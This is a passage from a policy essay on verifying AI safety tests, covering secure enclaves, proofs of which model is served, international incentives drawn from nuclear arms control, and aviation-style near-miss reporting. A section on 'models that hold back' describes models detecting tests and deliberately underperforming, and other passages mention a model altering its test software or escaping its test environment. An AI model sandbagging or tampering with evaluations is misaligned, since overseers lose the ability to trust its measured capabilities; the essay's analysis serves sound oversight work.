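| Each side tests at home | Both sides | Only the developer | No, unless the developer adds proofs |

Of these options, only the enclave lets the government check a result while both secrets stay where they are. It also relies more than the others on technology that few people can inspect.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

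A developer could pass the test with a cautious model and then sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose to prevent this by publishing the test result in a permanent log, next to a hash of the weights. The developer would serve its customers from enclaves, which wouldn't start unless the weights matched the hash. Each customer would get a signed record showing that the answer it received came from the tested model.

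Serving customers from enclaves is practical for at least some products. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise messages without letting Meta read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust data that the enclave has not measured, meaning included in its fingerprint. If the fingerprint covers only the weights, a developer can change the product a great deal without altering them, for example by removing a filter or giving the model new tools.

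A less demanding option is to check a random sample of replies with cryptographic proofs. If a developer secretly used another model for 1% of requests, an inspector who checked 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The developer must not know in advance which replies the inspector will choose. Participants in the AViD workshop thought that proving which model is running was feasible with current methods. They also thought it would be commercially useful, because it would help a developer discover that an intruder had tampered with its servers.

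Developers often make small changes to a model after release, and any change to the weights changes the hash, so the updated model would fail a strict match. The government would have to either repeat the test each time or agree on which changes are too small to matter. Schnabl and colleagues solve a simple case, where a developer compresses its model. The enclave does the compression itself and signs a record linking the two versions, but this does not show whether the compressed model is equally safe.

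### Models that hold back

An enclave can prove that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that those answers reflect the model's full ability. A model that detects the test and deliberately answers badly will get a low score with or without an enclave. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for.

Hiding the 200 questions prevents the developer from training its model to fail those in particular, but it could still train the model to do badly on anything about pathogens. If the only output is pass or fail, nobody can read the replies and notice suspiciously basic mistakes.

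However, enclaves could make deeper tests easier to accept. Trask and colleagues note that some evaluations require direct access to the weights, including those that look for signs of concealed knowledge in a model's internal activity. A developer that would never hand over its weights might let an evaluator's program examine them inside an enclave. The developer and evaluator would have to limit the program's output more carefully, because data on the model's internal activity can expose parts of the model.

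Enclaves may also help contain models. If an enclave allows no outgoing connections, a tester is much less likely to let a model onto the internet by mistake, as happened with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But many hacking tests need a network, so evaluators would have to build a realistic imitation of one inside the enclave.

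### When nobody trusts the chips

The government and the developer in our example are probably subject to the same laws and buy chips from the same companies. American and Chinese officials would find it much harder to agree on hardware. The enclaves in these pilots relied on chips or cloud services from American companies, and the Chinese government might suspect that American intelligence had the keys. The United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips.

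Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of enclave, so that each side can rely on the result from a make it trusts. This makes results harder to fake but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each of three makes has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others. An attacker could fake every result only if all three were flawed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. But a single flawed enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 14%.

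Whoever holds the machine can attack it physically, and current enclaves give only limited protection against a well-equipped attacker. Participants in the AViD workshop doubted that a government should rely only on records produced by chips inside a rival's data centre. They discussed adding sensors outside the chips to measure power use, which could show roughly what kind of work the chips were doing without revealing much else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the same problem. Sensors might reveal a forbidden training run, but they can't show whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen.

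Most research on verifying international AI agreements concerns broader rules about chips, training and research rather than tests of a model's abilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is doing banned research. Some of them, such as protecting whistleblowers and running sting operations, need no special hardware.

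The two broadest reports, both from July 2025, are cautiously hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) studies five families of possible agreements. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says it outlines workable approaches but identifies severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one fails. It also says the research problems it lists need significant progress before states could check each other with confidence. The enclave test of Gemini and the faster proofs have since brought progress, but mostly for parties who already trust the same chip makers.

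### Results that never appear

In the procedure above, the party that hosts the enclave can switch it off. The developer can't see how its model is doing, but it could stop a test it expected to go badly, or refuse to approve one. Schnabl and colleagues' public log would help if the enclave had to record the start of each test as well as the result, because a missing result would then at least be visible.

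A developer can also try many versions of a model and report only the one that does best. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier developer that privately tested 27 versions on a popular ranking site before publishing the top scorer. In a safety test, the developer would pick the version with the lowest score on dangerous questions. If all 27 versions had a 60% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly, the lowest score would be about 53% through luck alone. The government can prevent this by requiring the developer to commit to one version before the test, or by recording every attempt.

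The government can suppress results too. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to hold back its evaluations, and an enclave would not have prevented that. The two sides could agree in advance to have the enclave publish the result automatically, but a government that classifies its questions may well want to classify the score.

### Which refusals would this answer?

Enclaves help most when a party refuses testing because it fears theft. A developer that denies evaluators access to its weights because they might copy them, or take what they learn to a competitor, could let the evaluators run an agreed program without either risk. A government that withholds its best test questions from developers could use them without revealing them. Allies might gain the most. For example, UK AISI could test an unreleased American model on a machine in the United States without any American official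 seeing the British questions.

However, if reports of the White House's request are right, an enclave would not have satisfied it in September 2026, because two governments can't both be the first to examine the same model.

An enclave also wouldn't help a developer that fears how the result will be used. A failed test would still give regulators a reason to delay the product and plaintiffs a document to cite, however well the enclave protected the weights. Using an enclave would make the staffing problem worse, at least for now, because it adds code reviews and legal agreements to testing.

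An enclave is also a poor substitute for an evaluator who works inside the company. METR's staff at Anthropic can read messages and ask colleagues why they made a decision, and nobody can write those questions in advance for both sides to approve. The AViD workshop raised the possibility that an AI model could do some of this reading, with access to confidential records and permission to share only its overall findings. Both sides would then have to trust the model's judgement, and judgement was the weak point of the AI agents that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI.

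## Could compensation, legal protection or penalties bring parties in?

Governments could compensate developers for the burdens of testing that remain even with secure enclaves, and compensate states for any advantage they may lose to a rival by holding back. They could also ensure that refusing would leave a party worse off than taking part.

### Matching the payment to the loss

An inducement only works if it makes up for what a party would lose by taking part. A grant of a few million dollars would matter little to OpenAI or Google, which are shorter of time than of money, but it could matter a great deal to a small government institute or to an evaluator that has to buy software flaws for a hacking test. Legal immunity would not help a developer that has no staff free to support the testers.

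| Loss | What could offset it | Who pays, and when | If the recipient breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing time spent on tests | Grants or free computing power | A government or industry fund, as each test finishes | Payments stop |
| Advantage given up by a state that holds back | Older models, safety methods or other technology | The leading state, in instalments | The leader stops sharing |
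| Sales lost while a product waits for tests | Government contracts or access to a market | Public buyers or regulators, once the developer has passed | The developer loses the contract or the market |
| Lawsuits and fines based on what a developer discloses | Immunity for some of the conduct it reports | Regulators and injured people, who give up claims | The immunity lapses |

Most of the cost of legal protection falls on people who are harmed and can no longer sue, so it looks free to the government that grants it. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would be "something for nothing". They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not have prevented.

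They are more favourable to safe harbours for the testers. An auditor's fee is small compared with the value of the company it examines, and that company could sue if a critical report hurt its share price. Some auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest models, which most need checking. Developers could reduce this risk without waiting for a law by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

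### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

The best-known trade of technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Several of them could have built one within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures. The final text included a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections.

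The direct aid has been modest. The agency's technical cooperation fund aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s, far less than the price of one nuclear power station. *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech by an American official, describes the United States as the largest contributor to this work. Many members probably benefited more from being able to buy reactors, fuel and training from abroad.

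About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, because many of the others rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Some historians also doubt that countries held back in exchange for nuclear technology, since the United States helped some countries that stayed outside the treaty.

India shows the danger of exchanging nuclear aid for promises of peaceful use. Canada gave it a research reactor for peaceful use, the United States supplied the heavy water, and India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear test in 1974. Suppliers then began to insist that countries join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. Research cited by Stafford and Trager suggests that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid are more likely to seek weapons. But one of those studies also found that countries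 that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

An AI version of this trade would be riskier. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant enriches and to what level. A general-purpose model that helps design vaccines may also help design pathogens, and a country that has the model's weights can remove the safeguards in private.

### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

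When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure and destroy many of its weapons. In 1991 Congress authorised up to $400 million for what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, or Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators behind it. The programme later received several hundred million dollars in most years. By 2013 it had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent the last warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996.

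The programme mostly bought equipment and hired contractors instead of giving governments cash, and American officials could check that a missile had been cut up. A government that broke its promise usually lost the next project, though this did not always protect the money already spent. The United States put nearly $100 million into a Russian plant for disposing of rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch spacecraft. Critics in Congress also objected that American spending on disposing of old Russian weapons let Russia spend more of its own money on new ones.

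Political disputes interrupted the programme and eventually ended most of it in Russia. American law required the president to certify that Russia was committed to its arms control obligations, and new projects stalled in 2002 when the Bush administration would not. Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013, partly because it disliked terms that protected American contractors from liability. At the end of 2014, it stopped most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material.

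The missiles stayed destroyed after the payments ended. Joint testing of AI would not have such a lasting result, because each new model needs a new test. A government that paid a rival to take part would have to keep paying, and would learn nothing about models released after either side withdrew.

Nunn-Lugar also solved a different problem from most of those in AI. Russia had its own reasons to secure its weapons in the 1990s but could not afford the work. Money might similarly help a poorly funded AI institute test more models, but it helps less when a government can afford the tests and does not want a rival to see the results.

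Ukraine's experience may also make other countries wary of trading an advantage for a promise. In 1994 it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for fuel for its power stations, financial help, and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. It received the fuel, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

### Why technology can sometimes buy what cash cannot

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to study when such a trade could survive without an enforcer. Two countries, a leader and a laggard, decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and has a chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both countries.

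Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so its lead stays the same size. If either side breaks the deal, the sharing ends and they go back to competing. The leader gains a safe path to the breakthrough, the laggard gains technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Whether the deal works depends heavily on the size of the lead. In one numerical example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to overtake. If the lead is three, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries.

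Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. In the same example, losing the race lowers a country's payoff by 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to 1, the leader refuses to share however small its lead is, because losing is no longer bad enough to make sharing worthwhile.

In the model, cash can also fail where technology works. Suppose a leader would pay up to 3 this year to avoid a race. Cash doesn't help the laggard keep up, so the lead grows. The most the leader would pay falls to 2 next year, 1 the year after and then nothing, because by then the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again in the third year, while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it has less reason to pay in the second year, and the same reasoning can undo the deal from the start. Sharing technology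 avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise.

Cash is not always worse. It can work if discoveries come slowly, and for some values it succeeds where technology fails.

The deal can work even with weak monitoring. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still comply when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, since it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. The leader can also share discoveries on fixed dates if the laggard has no way to see what it has found. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share by a given date, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating.

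The model assumes that knowledge comes in equal units, which is unrealistic, and it leaves out war, sabotage and any third country. Gan also points out that an agreement to hold back lasts only while each country has time to respond to the other's secret advances, and there is less time when the rival is close behind. The same small gap that makes a leader willing to pay therefore makes cheating more dangerous. The two results are compatible, but together they narrow the range in which a deal could work.

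### Can a country share with a rival it is holding back?

American policy towards China is nearly the opposite of this bargain, because the United States is trying to widen its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Dennis, Manning and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically (*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025). Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt an American promise of future benefits if the United States made it while tightening those restrictions.

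The two policies can coexist if the benefits do little to help China build stronger models. The United States could offer warnings about dangerous behaviour, methods for preventing accidents, or the results of medical research done with AI. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already gives China satellite tracking data to help prevent collisions in space.

Those benefits may be too small to win much cooperation. China would probably value an easing of the restrictions themselves more, and the United States could relax them in steps. For example, it could license a fixed number of chips after each completed round of joint tests and stop if China refused the next round. Neither side would have to trust the other for long. But the United States could not recall the chips, and China could use them for any purpose once the tests were over.

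Access to finished American models is safer to offer but less valuable to receive, because the provider can monitor and withdraw it. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models in June 2026 because of export controls. In general, a leader is least willing to give a rival benefits that the rival can keep.

Promises about the distant future are even harder to make credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival if it gained overwhelming power from AI, and identifies two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger, and a later government might not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. Spending money now to show good faith would not help much, since a government with bad intentions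 would be willing to spend the same amount to gain time.

One of their more speculative ideas is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over a network. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

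Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow:

- If the United States gets its property back on a fixed date, it can simply wait until then to break the promise. Chips partly avoid this because they can stay abroad indefinitely while Americans use them.
- Nobody knows how much would be enough. A deposit large enough to restrain a dominant country may be larger than any government would agree to.
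- A country with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force, although it would have to act before the host could destroy it.

They describe sharing AI's future wealth as far outside current policy, and it seems excessive as an incentive for joint testing. A leading state can more credibly promise small benefits that arrive at the same time as the tests, such as chip licences tied to individual rounds.

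### What smaller countries could be offered

Smaller countries have less to give up, so less compensation may be enough to bring them in. Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit that richer countries could share: resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and a share of the profits. A government could make any of these conditional on the recipient following common safety standards, including rules on testing and reporting.

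The record of foreign aid is discouraging, as only five of 31 donor countries met the United Nations' spending target in 2023. Companies could adopt a "windfall clause", a legally binding promise to give away part of their profits if these ever became enormous. Companies can more easily promise money they may never earn, but that uncertainty also makes the promise a poor inducement to a government that has to decide about testing now.

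An offer also won't attract a party that would get the benefit anyway. Anyone can already download capable open models, and the price of using the best closed ones keeps falling. Reliable access to the newest models would be worth more, but the supplying country could use it to pressure the others. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around promised benefits and then loses them can end up more vulnerable than before.

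Some countries might prefer to build their own frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their computing power, researchers and data, citing CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

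Computing power is the harder part. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it would cost more than $20 billion. They argue that the partnership could stay near the frontier by choosing its research carefully, without matching American spending.

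A partnership like this could make outside testing a condition of membership, and members would gain a model that no foreign government could switch off. They would also have something to offer in an exchange of tests with the United States or China. But Dennis and colleagues warn that more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to cut corners on safety. Whether the partnership reduced overall risk would depend on how strictly its members tested their own model.

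### How pilots report their own mistakes

Payment does not address a developer's fear of being punished for what it reveals. American aviation has dealt with that fear for half a century by keeping the people who collect reports separate from those who impose penalties.

An investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the aviation system were not sharing information, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. In April 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, began asking pilots and others to report hazards. On an early form, the FAA promised not to discipline anyone over an incident they reported within five days. But people still had to confess to the regulator until August 1975, when the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead.

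The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011) describes how a pilot who, for example, strays into the wrong airspace can report it to NASA. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as a receipt, and keeps no copy of it. It then passes urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes what it learns from the reports. The FAA may not ask NASA for identifying information or use a report to discipline anyone involved.

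The FAA can still learn about the mistake in another way, such as from an air traffic controller. It may then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

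The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA sends the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. NASA bars its analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or airlines. The FAA said in 2011 that there had been no breach of confidentiality in more than 34 years.

AI developers could use a similar system for near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but harmed nobody outside the company. The attack on Hugging Face would be more like an accident, so it would get no protection and Hugging Face could still seek compensation.

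CAISI would be poorly suited to NASA's role. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic, so developers might not trust it to keep reports from the department's other offices. A research body with no power over AI companies would be a better choice.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a few technical details could reveal which company had the near miss. The five-year rule would need to change too, because a company with thousands of employees is much more likely than one pilot to make a second mistake. Individual employees might be easier to protect, and their reports could expose problems that managers would rather hide.

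The aviation waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so a passenger can still sue. Similarly, a promise from a federal AI agency would not bind private plaintiffs or California's attorney general, who used incidents at OpenAI in a lawsuit against the company. Congress would probably have to pass a law keeping the reports out of court. That law could still let an injured person sue over the reported conduct using other evidence.

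### What the law already requires

Governments can also require developers to take part. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier developers, but the laws require disclosure more often than outside testing.

| Law | Main duties | Outside testing | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Developers must describe any use of outside evaluators but need not use them | $1 million per violation |
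| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No duty to admit outside testers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, with fines for these developers possible since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

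For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, while California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million. The company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the California fine would hardly affect its decisions. The company may worry more about a lawsuit that exposes internal documents.

Under the European law, the Commission can also restrict or recall a model that breaks the rules, so a developer must comply to keep its access to a large market. This threat works only if the market is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying. Meta kept one of its models out of the EU in 2024, complaining of unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. A country with far fewer customers than the EU would have much less power to insist on tests.

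Governments can also use their own spending to encourage participation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive work such as health care and defence. A developer that did not want government contracts could ignore the requirement. Even for developers that do want them, the contracts may be small compared with their other business. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million, a minor sum for companies of that size.

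Governments can also exclude a supplier for reasons unrelated to testing, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. A developer might therefore see a procurement rule as a threat to its independence, even if the officials who wrote it cared only about safety.

Insurance might give more buyers a financial reason to choose developers that allow audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether ordinary business policies cover harm from AI. Businesses would have this reason if they knew that they were uninsured, or that cover would cost less for an audited model.

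### Rewarding holdouts and inviting token compliance

Compensating reluctant parties can give others a reason to hold back. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year the United States promised it two power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready, in return for freezing its plutonium programme. Countries that had complied with the treaty received no such offer. The freeze lasted about eight years before the agreement collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The deal delayed the plutonium programme, but it also showed that a country could gain concessions by threatening to leave the treaty.

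A fund for AI testing could avoid this by paying everyone the same. Suppose four developers already accept outside tests and a fifth demands $10 million. Paying only the fifth is cheapest this year, but it would give the other four a reason to refuse next year. Paying all five costs $50 million but removes that reason. The fund could also pay late joiners less. The payment of 5 in the worked example helped for a related reason, because the party would lose it if inspectors caught it cheating.

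A company compelled to submit to a test can still cooperate as little as possible, by providing unhelpful staff, keeping the visit short and reading the law narrowly. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing rules contain few substantive standards and mostly require developers to have a safety policy of some kind. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak policy without learning whether its model is safe.

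One proposal is a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It could repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Another proposal is whistleblower bounties, which would give employees a reason to come forward if they knew their company had misled its auditors. These measures would make token compliance riskier, but they wouldn't make an unwilling company helpful.

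Inducements and penalties can be combined, as they are in aviation. Pilots must still report accidents, and the waiver of penalties rewards them for volunteering mistakes that nobody could have forced them to reveal. An AI law could likewise require developers to report any attack on outsiders and admit evaluators for a minimum period, with fines large enough to deter violations. It could reserve legal protection and the most valuable government contracts for developers that reported their near misses or gave evaluators deeper access.
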